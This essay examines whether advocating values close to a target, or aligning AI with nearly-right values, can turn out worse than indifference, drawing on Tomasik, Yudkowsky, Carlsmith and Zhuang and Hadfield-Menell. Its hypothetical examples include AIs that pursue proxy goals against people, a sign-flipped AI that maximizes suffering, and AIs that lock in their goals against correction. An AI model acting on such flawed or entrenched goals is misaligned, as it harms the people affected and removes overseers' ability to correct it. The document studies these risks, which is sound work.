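# When advocating values close to a target can be worse than not advocating them

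## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Moral advocacy, or values spreading, aims to change what people or AI systems value. Examples include campaigns against slavery, vegan leaflets and many sermons. Suppose an advocate persuades a stranger to care about wild animals, hoping she will help protect the forests they live in. She comes to care a great deal, decides that life in the forest is mostly hunger and disease, and spends her career getting forests cleared.

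Brian Tomasik, an American researcher and essayist on ethics, tells a version of this story, with characters named Anthony and Briana, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. The general worry is that people who adopt a value almost correctly may do more harm, by the standards of the person who spread it, than if they had stayed indifferent.

### The question

By the advocate's own values, is the expected outcome with the advocacy worse than the expected outcome without it?

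The target values are the ones the advocate holds and wants others to act on. They stay fixed, and every outcome is judged by them. "Expected" refers to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a campaign might have a 90% chance of an improvement that the advocate would score at 10, and a 10% chance that people take up a garbled version of her values, which she would score at −200. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, so the campaign is a bad bet even though it will very probably go well. If the bad outcome scored −50 instead, the expected value would be +4. So it isn't enough for an advocate to know that her campaigns usually turn out fine; she also needs some idea of how bad the bad outcome would be.

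"Without it" is easy to misread. The comparison is with a world in which the advocate did nothing, not one in which everyone understood her perfectly. A campaign that leaves half its converts with a muddled version of the message falls well short of the ideal, but it may still be far better than no campaign. Tomasik's general definition on Reducing Suffering uses the same baseline: one agent tries to specify a goal to another, the goal changes slightly in the process, and the result is worse than if the first agent had specified nothing. Even a clear example of this doesn't answer the question about expected value, since Anthony may win over a hundred ordinary conservationists for every Briana.

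This problem is easy to confuse with other complaints about advocacy. One is that advocacy doesn't change anyone's mind. If that's true, the outcomes with and without the campaign are about the same, and the advocate has wasted her time. But ineffective advocacy can't cause the problem discussed here. A value has to catch on before anyone can act on a distorted version of it, so the worry grows as advocacy becomes more effective.

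Another complaint is that advocacy is a poor use of money. Someone who says this can accept that a campaign does good but think that malaria nets or research would do more. The near-miss argument, by contrast, is that the campaign might leave things worse than they were.

Or a critic may think the target values are wrong. A rancher who believes that animals don't matter will object to Anthony's campaign even if every convert behaves exactly as Anthony hoped. In the near-miss argument, we accept the advocate's values for the sake of discussion and ask whether she is serving them.

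### Basic terms

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a collector who wants only paperclips, the function counts them, so a world with ten paperclips scores 10 and a world with none scores 0. Real people want many things, and their wants often conflict. Tomasik acknowledges this on Reducing Suffering, where he assumes that humanity has a single coherent utility function only for the sake of an example. Utility functions are still useful because they measure how much better or worse one outcome is than another, which we need to know to calculate an average. They also make it easy to describe a sign error, in which a minus sign in front of the function turns the best outcome into the worst. This happens in SignFlip, Tomasik's toy example of an AI that has the right utility function but minimizes it.

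An indifferent system is a powerful agent whose goal has nothing to do with the target values. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. According to a post on Econlib (2016), people are made of atoms that could become paperclips, so every person left alive means fewer paperclips. If that reasoning is right, an indifferent system may well kill everyone without any hostility. The AI version of the argument is that an AI with nearly the right goal could do even worse than this.

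What counts as worse depends on the values used to judge it, and two moral theories come up often. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness for an outcome and suffering against it, and tells people to maximize the sum. Negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering. A life with 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering scores +7 for a classical utilitarian and −3 for a negative utilitarian, while an empty planet scores 0 for both. A classical utilitarian should therefore accept a chance to create a billion such lives, and a negative utilitarian should refuse it. They would likewise disagree about an AI that filled a galaxy with mostly contented people, which would be very good by the first theory and very bad by the second, even though both advocates could describe their cause as "less suffering in the world". Advocates therefore have to state their values fairly precisely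 before anyone can say whether their advocacy has backfired.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts. A country that bans boiling lobsters alive has at least partly included lobsters. Advocates have tried to widen the circle to farmed animals, wild animals, insects and possible minds that run on computers. Once a being is inside the circle, people start acting on its behalf, and they can do so badly. Caring about beetles, for example, could lead someone to clear a forest for their sake, which nobody would otherwise do.

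Lock-in is a state in which the values that steer a civilization can no longer be changed. A constitution that forbids its own amendment is a weak form, since a revolution can still overturn it. An AI that controlled everything important and protected its own goals from change would be a strong form. Aligning an AI means giving it the goals that people intend it to have. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present, flawed values could lock in the flaws. The near-miss problem is related, but there the advocate considers the original values good, and the flaws come from copying them inaccurately.

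"Near miss" is the term most likely to mislead, because it already has an established meaning in accident safety. There it means an incident that caused no injury or damage but easily could have if the timing or position had been slightly different, as when two airliners pass a hundred metres apart. Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, instead uses the dictionary sense of something that falls just short of success, and he notes that the two meanings are roughly opposite. From here on, a "near miss" means falling just short of the target and causing harm by doing so.

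In this report, a near miss is an outcome in which people or AI systems adopt the target values almost correctly, but the error makes things much worse, judged by those values. This excludes a convert who gets a detail wrong and does slightly less good than she could have, and it excludes a paperclip maximizer, whose values are nowhere near the target.

### Why the long-term future comes in

Anthony's trouble with Briana could happen in a single county over twenty years. Most of the writing on near misses concerns much larger cases, for two reasons.

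The first is scale. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that Tomasik co-founded, warns that space colonization by humans or misaligned AI could produce cosmically significant amounts of suffering. More technology would not obviously help. The group's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that technology on Earth has allowed massive increases in suffering, even while it plausibly raised the average quality of human life. Industrial animal farming is a clear example.

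Suppose an error in values ruins one life in a thousand. Among eight billion people, it ruins eight million lives. Among 10<sup>20</sup> people living around many stars, it ruins 10<sup>17</sup> lives, about twelve million times the present human population. But the number of lives it doesn't ruin grows in the same proportion. If those lives are good and the advocate counts happiness, a bigger future doesn't turn a good bet into a bad one, because it multiplies the good along with the harm.

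Permanence is the other reason, and it supports the argument more strongly. When a human campaign goes wrong, people usually get a chance to notice and correct it. Anthony can argue with Briana in the local paper, the county can vote her out, and somebody can replant the trees. This is a large part of why advocates can be relaxed about the occasional strange convert. An AI that fixed its goals early, with an error in them, would remove that chance for everyone who came later. Lock-in would also protect a correct result from backsliding, so it isn't bad in itself. But the values would have to be right when they were fixed, because nearly right ones couldn't be corrected later.

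Advocacy among ordinary people could influence such an AI indirectly, because people decide what the AI is for and their values shape what they ask of it. A campaign that changes public opinion about insects might therefore change how many insects, or insect-like minds, a future civilization creates and how it treats them.

Considering the long term also makes extinction harder to use as a baseline. Discussions of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have often treated human extinction as the main thing to fear. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) place suffering risks, or s-risks, alongside extinction. These are outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, so judging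 whether an outcome is "worse than extinction" requires specifying what happens after the extinction.

How much this matters depends on what one expects of the future. Someone who doubts that civilization will ever leave the solar system, or that any AI will hold its goals fixed for long, can still accept that near misses happen. For that person, the problem is on a more familiar scale, and the main evidence to examine is the record of ordinary moral campaigns.

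### Where the argument came from

An early version of the near-miss idea appeared by May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* argued that a nearly friendly AI ("FAI" stands for friendly AI) could be more dangerous than one whose makers had never attempted friendliness. In October 2013, a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) said that the distribution of "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" around friendly ones was an open question that mattered for strategy. David Althaus wrote an explanation of near misses in 2014, to which Tomasik refers his readers. By July 2016, the idea had its own heading in the Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety*, which listed ways AI could lead to suffering and placed near misses between controlled AI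 gone bad and uncontrolled AI. During these years, people also debated moral advocacy separately. The reading list on *Moral advocacy*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, includes Tomasik's *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* from April 2013, Paul Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* from that June, and Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* from July 2017. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering, written in 2018 or later (it looks back on online comments from 2017 and 2018), connects the two discussions by claiming that sometimes "better promoting your values can make the future worse according to your values".

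The people in this history are closely connected, so agreement among them should probably count for less than agreement among strangers. The Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, employed both Sotala and Gloor, and Tomasik thanks Gloor and credits Baumann's critiques in his essay. Tomasik relies on toy cases and informal reasoning, and he acknowledges his uncertainty. He thinks spreading one's values is often good, and says he has no settled view on whether near-miss risk makes concern for suffering harmful on balance.

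### The order of the judgement

An advocate first needs to know whether values closer to the target always lead to better outcomes. If they did, every successful campaign would be an improvement. Otherwise, she needs to know what can go wrong. An agent may end up pursuing the reverse of the value she stated, or it may pursue that value but carry it out badly, and a precaution against one of these failures may not prevent the other.

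Both failures can sound like science fiction when the agent is an AI in charge of a galaxy. Human cases in which concern for others did harm are a useful check, because people can look at what happened and argue about why. The advocate then has to weigh how probable and how bad the failures are against how good success would be. This comparison means little if her influence fades within a generation or provokes a backlash, so she has to estimate those risks too. Then she can choose which values to advocate, to whom, and how.

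## Checking whether a nearer value gives a better outcome

In 2012, the LessWrong draft *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* used examples of almost-friendly AIs to challenge the idea that values are like places on a map, where an advocate who moves a stranger halfway toward her own view gains half of what she wanted and every further step is an improvement.

One AI truly loves mankind but concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, that humanity is like an old, sick dog and needs putting down. It releases a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. Another AI cuts people's brains apart because the two hemispheres have slightly different desires. The game developer who wrote the draft doubted that programmers could avoid mistakes like these, since they can't even write a safe autopilot on the first try.

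Whether these AIs would be worse than an indifferent one depends on how the indifferent one behaves. The author thought it might leave people alone, because evolution has no trace of friendliness but still produced humans, who sign whaling treaties and keep lists of endangered species. An AI whose only goal is to help people, however, will do something to them even if that goal has a bug. A commenter argued that even a very slight convenience would give an indifferent AI reason enough to exterminate people, since almost any goal takes resources and people are resources.

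If that commenter is right, the draft's examples are much less convincing. The bliss virus and the paperclip maximizer both kill everybody, but only the virus gives its victims bliss. Another commenter remarked that the nearly friendly examples all seemed better than dying. A convincing near miss has to be worse than whatever the indifferent system would have done, so being horrible isn't enough.

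A third commenter restated the argument in three steps. First, as designs approach friendliness, they become potentially much worse than random AIs that just kill everyone. Second, human error makes it almost certain that people will build either a bad random AI or a monstrous almost-friendly one, even when they think the design is good. Third, it therefore isn't obvious that pushing toward friendly AI helps. The commenter had reworded the second step to allow for wide misses after someone objected that builders aren't reliable enough to be sure of getting close, and are "far, far more likely" to build an AI that simply kills us. The objector still saw a good point in the argument, but put the chance of a worse-than-extinction result well below 50%.

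This reply concerns how often near misses happen, not how bad they are. It is also less reassuring for someone advocating to humans. Builders of an AI may start from nothing and miss the target by a wide margin, but people already share most of the advocate's concepts and instincts, so those who accept the message at all will probably end up with values close to the ones advocated.

In a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI asked how worse-than-paperclip AIs are distributed around friendly ones, and how much extra effort a project that could already build general AI would need to get past them. If a little more work would be enough, that is a reason to do it, but if much more were needed, that might be a reason not to start. Muehlhauser expected to learn the answer by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair". Theoretical arguments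 since then have mostly addressed the simpler question of whether small errors in values make the outcome much worse.

### Fragile value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be this bad, but he thinks more than one would.

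He calls these futures "dull" and "pointless", but nobody in them is in torment. By his values they score about zero, the same as a universe of paperclips, so they show that an almost correct copy can be worthless, but not that it can be worse than indifference. Other people would score them differently. A classical utilitarian, for example, might rate the endless replay very highly if the experience was pleasant enough.

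*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), also published in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that even a future of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, because a near-ideal future ("eutopia") is a narrow target. The essay treats value as a product of factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each running from 0 to 1. A civilization that gets every factor 80% right achieves 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the best possible value. If it gets nine perfectly right but the tenth is zero, it achieves no value.

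This is still lost value. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) compares reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is bigger and closer. A small target is hard to hit, but that doesn't make a near miss worse than not trying. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value would be barren or neutral. Our own world with all the pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of what a great future could achieve, but most people would be glad to have it.

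The multiplication suggests how getting closer to the target values could do harm, if one of the factors can be negative. Suppose the tenth factor is −0.5 because the civilization has misunderstood what makes a life worth living. The product is about −0.07 if the other nine factors are 0.8, and −0.5 if they are all 1, so every improvement to the civilization's other values makes the outcome worse. Nobody has measured these factors, though, and real values may not multiply like this.

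### Why powerful agents pull similar values apart

In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal reason to expect fragility. The closest he has found is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two utility functions, one right and one slightly wrong, can agree on the cases people usually meet. A powerful optimizer searches far beyond those cases, where the agreement may break down. There, an outcome's top score on the wrong function is no evidence about its score on the right one, so one should expect the outcome to be about as good as one picked at random.

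For most people, a random arrangement of matter is worth little, so the slightly wrong optimizer again does only as well as the paperclip maximizer. For a negative utilitarian, such an arrangement would be close to ideal, since it almost certainly contains nobody who could suffer.

Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies to humans. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar bodies and ways of thinking, and often read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians for nothingness. Two classical utilitarians who disagreed slightly about which pleasure is best would each regard the other's universe as a waste. Carried far enough, the argument implies that each person should trust only himself, and only until something minor, such as reading a book or feeling ill, changes his values slightly.

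He doesn't accept that conclusion and calls the premises questionable in many ways. He expects many humans to produce outcomes far better than paperclips. He also thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that takes over everything and then optimizes without limit. People with different values live together tolerably well now, partly because checks and balances stop any of them from becoming a dictator. One of his commenters added that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share one's values, and that this difference in values doesn't seem to make the growth bad for anyone. An argument that implied otherwise would need revising.

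So a small misunderstanding is less dangerous in a convert who votes and writes letters than in one who designs the goals of a very powerful AI. But this doesn't explain how the misunderstanding could make things worse than indifference would. Random errors would lead to random outcomes, and hardly any random outcome contains minds.

In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests that AIs with nearly human values would create many more creatures of the kind that humans sympathize with. An AI that has learned that minds matter will make minds, but if it is slightly wrong about what makes them happy, it may fill space with beings who suffer. Suppose it makes a trillion of them. A classical utilitarian would value the outcome at +5 trillion points if each life is worth +5, and at −5 trillion if each is worth −5. A paperclip maximizer would score roughly zero because it makes no such beings.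 The AI with nearly human values could therefore produce a much better or much worse outcome than the paperclip maximizer, depending on what it still gets wrong.

This mechanism is plausible but unproven. It works only if the AI gets "make minds" right and "make them happy" wrong, as in MisconfiguredMinds, Tomasik's toy case of an AI that tries to create happy minds but builds minds that suffer. An AI with the opposite error would make fewer minds than it should, but they would all be happy.

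Nearness does guarantee a good result if "near" means that the error in the values varies little across all possible outcomes. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out, and that the fragility lies in defining them. Let U be the right utility function, and let W be an error that varies by at most one point across all possible outcomes. An AI that maximizes U + W may give up some U to gain some W, but it can gain at most one point of W, so it will give up at most one point of U. If one point is a small loss, the outcome is nearly the best possible, however powerful the AI is.

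Yudkowsky's examples don't contradict this. A mind without boredom has almost the same description as a human mind, but their utility functions are far apart because they assign wildly different scores to an eternity of the same experience. An advocate wants her converts to score outcomes much as she does. She can observe that they use her words and agree with her about pigs and puppies, but she can't easily check their scores for outcomes that nobody has thought of yet, and the guarantee has to hold for those too.

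### Matching the ideal where it can't be reached

Economists found a related flaw in the map picture in the 1950s. Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets make an economy efficient, meaning that no one can gain unless someone else loses. No real economy meets those conditions everywhere, and in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that meeting them wherever possible may be a mistake. If one industry can't meet its condition for efficiency, the best achievable result will generally require the others to depart from theirs. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey drew the lesson that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with the context.

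An advocate can run into the same problem. Suppose she scores a group of converts by the formula

20 × accuracy × zeal − zeal²

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well they have understood her, zeal measures how hard they push, and the last term is the disruption they cause. With perfect accuracy, the best level of zeal is 10, which scores 200 − 100 = 100. Now suppose that accuracy never gets above 0.3. Keeping zeal at its ideal level of 10 gives 60 − 100 = −40. Cutting it to 3 gives 18 − 9 = 9. Zero zeal, meaning that the converts do nothing, gives 0. So the group that matches her ideal in one respect out of two does worse than a group of indifferent people, and a lukewarm group does best.

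These numbers illustrate the lesson but don't prove the theorem, and they fall below zero only because the disruption term is large. The theorem has no indifferent baseline. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) extends the theorem from economics to moral principles such as freedom and equality, and repeats an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches the ideal in two features and the Mercedes in none. The buyer may still prefer the Ford to walking.

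Wiens also points out that Lipsey and Lancaster assume continuous functions, which political theorists tend to miss. Continuity means that a small enough change in an option makes only a small change in its value, so their theorem covers exactly the cases where approximating the ideal is most tempting. But continuity doesn't protect the advocate much, because it limits the damage from small differences between outcomes, and a small difference between two agents' values may lead them to choose outcomes that have almost nothing in common.

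In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the result shows less than people suppose. It concerns ratios between features, and it requires features that trade off against each other and interact. Zeal and accuracy interact in the formula above because they are multiplied together. If each added a separate amount to the score, the best level of zeal would be the same however little the converts understood. Schwarz thinks that goods worth having for their own sake probably do add up separately. As long as more of each is always better, he finds it plausible that the achievable state closest to the ideal is also the best achievable one.

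The proviso matters in cases like Schwarz's example of a feature whose ideal amount is 7, where only amounts below 6 are possible. The best achievable amount might be 2, because value can dip as the amount rises toward 7. If he is right about basic goods, an advocate who spreads exactly what she values for its own sake is less likely to run into second-best problems than one who spreads means to it. But most campaigns spread means. Anthony assumed that "Protect the forest" was a means to the welfare of the animals in it, and its worth depends on whether their lives are good.

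### Leaving something off the list

A value can also go wrong because part of it is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several goods and a robot whose instructions cover only some of them. The person's utility rises with each good, but limited resources keep her from having unlimited amounts of all of them. The robot keeps increasing the score it was told to increase.

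One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18. The best possible allocation is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. The system may at first move toward that allocation and increase utility, but it then keeps raising revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two. If none of the four can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1.

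Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem shows that a fixed and incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, whichever goods the designers include. The theorem has two main conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, when each additional unit of a good matters less than the last. Second, at least one of the missing goods must be able to fall low enough. In the calculation above, goods could not fall below zero, so the damage stopped at 14.1. There is no such limit if a missing good can become deeply negative, as perhaps well-being can.

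"Worse" here means worse than the starting state. Suppose an indifferent AI wants the website's resources for paperclips. It drives all four goods to zero, for a total of 0, which is worse than the incomplete recommender's 14.1. In this model, an indifferent AI that wants all the resources can never do better than an AI with an incomplete list, because it pushes every good to its floor, while the AI with the incomplete list lets only the missing goods fall to theirs. But if the indifferent AI leaves the website alone, the total stays at 18, and the incomplete list has done harm. The comparison therefore depends on whether an indifferent AI would take the resources, which LessWrong commenters disagreed about in 2012. The model also leaves out Tomasik's mechanism, in which pursuing one good (more minds) creates new opportunities for harm.

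Two changes to the model prevent the damage. The first is to have the robot hold every unmentioned good at its present level, although it is hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has thought to mention. The second is to let the person revise the list as the world changes, so that it includes whatever matters most to her at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can react. A movement whose members still listen to criticism can similarly revise what it advocates, but lock-in would prevent further revision.

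Slightly rewarding the wrong thing can be as bad as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an instrumental goal, which is only a means, to reach a terminal goal worth a large reward M. Its designers mistakenly also give it a reward of M/20 for each step it spends at the instrumental goal. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, going to the terminal goal gives an average reward of about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 5. The agent therefore stays there and never does what its designers wanted. An animal charity could stall in the same way if its staff came to care a little about membership figures for their own sake. Its effort would be wasted, but the animals would be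 no worse off than if the charity had never existed.

Good things left off an AI's list of values can still arise as by-products. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* observed that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. People may also want autonomy mostly because it gets them other things, in which case an AI that provided those things might not need autonomy on its list. Harms can be by-products too, so a system can produce large amounts of suffering without having that as a goal.

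### The curve of near-miss risk

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere between. His curve plots that risk against the amount of AI-alignment research that humanity does. With no research, the AI is something like a paperclip maximizer, which can't narrowly miss human values because nobody has pointed it toward them. With perfect research, its values match human values exactly. The risk is basically zero at both ends and positive in the middle.

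One way to see why is to multiply a project's chance of getting close to the target by its chance of making a harmful error if it does. The percentages here are invented.

| Alignment effort | Chance of getting close | Chance of a harmful error, if close | Near-miss risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | does not arise | 0% |
| A little | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| A lot | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Very much | 95% | 5% | about 5% |
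| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Whether to do more research depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know. The near-miss risk is the chance of getting close times the chance of a harmful error, so more research raises the risk when the first chance grows by a larger factor than the second shrinks. For example, research might raise the chance of getting close from 10% to 12%, a factor of 1.2. If it also cuts the chance of error from 60% to 54%, a factor of about 1.1, the near-miss risk rises from 6% to about 6.5%. If it cuts the chance of error from 60% to 40% instead, a factor of 1.5, the risk falls to 4.8%.

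We would therefore need evidence about both chances to locate the present world on the curve. If AI projects usually fail by producing systems with no recognizable human concerns, the world is probably on the left of the curve. If they produce systems that mostly do what people want but go wrong in particular ways, the world is further right. The outcome then depends on how bad the remaining errors are and whether more research removes the worst ones first. It would also help to know how often testing catches such errors while people can still correct them. Muehlhauser hoped to learn roughly this by building things.

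Avoiding alignment research may not keep AI at the safe left end of the curve. In the 2012 comments, someone cited the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that nobody is trying to build a random AI. The first AI to reach general intelligence is likely to have a built-in representation of humans and a tendency to interact with them. On that view, ordinary commercial development moves AI toward the dangerous middle even without alignment research.

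The curve also shows only one variable, which moral advocacy doesn't necessarily change. Alignment research changes how accurately an AI carries out human values, while advocacy changes the values themselves. Persuading the public to care about insects may add insects to the things an error could affect without changing the chance of an error.

### Suffering that an indifferent AI might cause

Tomasik cautions that his curve shows only near-miss risk. A low point on it could still be a terrible future, because an AI indifferent to minds might create suffering as a means to something else. For example, a paperclip maximizer might simulate humans or animals in unbearable pain as part of some useful computation. One of the 2012 commenters suggested a possible reason for such simulations: an unfriendly AI would have reason to learn a lot about humans, and scanning and simulating them might serve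 that purpose better than keeping them alive.

A near-miss AI might have learned enough of human values to avoid causing the worst agonies. Tomasik suggests that even the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might know not to create people being tortured or animals being eaten alive. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they would create far fewer sentient beings than a well-aligned AI would, and therefore perhaps less suffering.

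So the earlier comparison rated the paperclip maximizer too favorably by giving it a score of zero for making no minds. Suppose that an indifferent AI spends 1% of its computing power on simulated minds, all of which suffer, while a near-miss AI spends 90% on minds, one in a thousand of which suffers equally badly. The indifferent AI then devotes 1% of its computing power to suffering, and the near-miss AI 0.09%. If one in ten of the near-miss AI's minds suffered, its share would be 9%, and the indifferent AI would be better. Nobody knows these proportions, and Tomasik says it isn't obvious which kind of AI poses more risk. But he thinks the few near misses resembling SignFlip could be devastating enough to make near-miss AIs the greater risk, even if such cases are very unlikely.

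The indifferent baseline can thus range from harmless neglect to quick extinction to much incidental torment. To avoid that baseline, an advocate who expects torment should accept more risk of a near miss than one who expects neglect.

### Safety measures that only delay failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a similarly uncomfortable conclusion by another route. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so handing it over exchanges a few broken bones for a probable death. The AI version has four premises:

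1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
4. If one expects an action to make things worse, one shouldn't do it.

These premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise.

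In both this argument and Tomasik's, partial success is worse than no attempt, but for different reasons. Here, the chalk does harm by giving AI time to become more powerful, whatever its values are. In a near miss, the harm comes from the content of the AI's values and could happen at a fixed level of power. A permanent cap on what AI can do would therefore answer the climber argument without preventing every near miss. Tomasik's curve also comes back down to zero at perfect success, whereas the climber has no such point to aim for because her fall is certain.

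That certainty is hard to accept. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and would do 100 units of harm. With them, the failure would do 130 units of harm, but there is a 30% chance that it never happens. The expected harm with safety measures is 0.7 × 130 = 91, which is less than 100, so the measures are worth having. Cappelen and colleagues call people who reason this way optimists, and answer that safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and switches. They add that safety requires precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas random exertions of power do plenty of damage. If the possible harm grows without limit, safety would have to become almost perfect. This is a serious point about the very long run, but it doesn't show that failure is certain.

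Another reply is that outcomes should be judged by total harm rather than by the first failure. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, where only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly. Premise 2 links total harm to the first failure without showing that the two are correlated. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but answer that AI may be different, since nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and a small early one might lead people to prevent them.

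Others would accept that the climber will fall and try to soften the landing. The philosophers doubt that this would work against a truly powerful AI, but they discuss an example that is a problem for their own argument. Handles fixed to the rock face help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she slips, so she may be hurt less even though she falls from a greater height. For the advocate, chalk might be the money and political skill that let a movement grow before anyone has checked what its members believe. Handles would be habits of open argument, which also help a movement grow but give its members a chance to catch a mistake before they have acted on it much.

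## Checking for reversal of the stated value

An agent can learn a value perfectly and still pursue its opposite. In Tomasik's SignFlip case on Reducing Suffering, an AI holds an exact copy of V, humanity's utility function, and its makers tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then changes a single digit in the computer's memory, which puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI now maximizes −V, as cleverly and thoroughly as before, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

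The AI would eventually work out that its makers wanted the opposite. Tomasik notes that this helps only if the AI cares what they wanted.

A more accurate V helps an AI that has the right sign, but makes the outcome worse if the sign is reversed. If V were a crude version that only counts smiling faces, a reversed AI would want as few smiles as possible. An empty planet has none, so the outcome would be about as bad as paperclips. If a better version subtracted screams from smiles, the reversed AI might fill a galaxy with loudspeakers playing screams. If a still better version counted real happiness and subtracted real suffering, the reversed AI would have to create conscious beings and hurt them.

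SignFlip therefore needs V to be nearly perfect and the sign to be wrong, which is an unusual combination. Carlsmith's point about powerful optimizers also applies to minimizers, so an AI that minimizes an inaccurate V might just kill everyone.

### How advocacy can add victims

Most people give insects no moral weight. If V reflects their view, a tormented ant doesn't lower V, so an AI with the sign of V reversed has no reason to create one. But if an advocate convinces humanity that insects matter, and the AI learns the new V with its sign reversed, the AI has a reason to fill the future with tormented ants and cockroaches.

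To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose the resources needed to torment one human could instead torment a million insects. If people value an insect at nothing, the reversed AI spends everything on tormenting humans. If the advocate persuades them to value an insect at one hundred-thousandth of a human, a million insects count as much as ten humans, and the AI switches entirely to insects. Suppose she herself values an insect at a thousandth of a human. By her standards, tormenting a million insects is as bad as tormenting a thousand humans, so her campaign has made the outcome a thousand times worse.

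Modest success would have changed nothing in this example. If she had persuaded people to value an insect at only one ten-millionth of a human, a million insects would have counted as a tenth of a human, and the AI would still have chosen humans.

Someone who campaigns against torturing people barely changes V or −V, because nearly everyone already agrees with him and V already includes his value. The advocate for insects can change V a great deal because hardly anyone else advocates for them. Her campaign is therefore unusually good if the sign is right and unusually bad if it is wrong. Tomasik concludes that people with a rare moral view probably shouldn't promote it in SignFlip scenarios. How much this should worry them depends on how likely those scenarios are, but on his rough figures, any probability above one in a million could matter to someone who wants to reduce suffering.

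Moving people between classical and negative utilitarianism wouldn't help, because the worst outcome under both theories is as much suffering as possible and no happiness.

A person persuaded by the advocate's leaflet about insects is very unlikely to reverse its message and try to make insects suffer. Tomasik thinks that basic human instincts prevent the worst changes in values, and he finds it hard to imagine many people wanting as much suffering as physically possible. For the harm to occur, an AI has to take its values from people the advocate has influenced and then get the sign wrong.

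### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe being turned into paperclips. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome, so that no simple error can turn one into the other. An AI that maximizes an exact V breaks this rule, because one flipped sign would make it minimize V.

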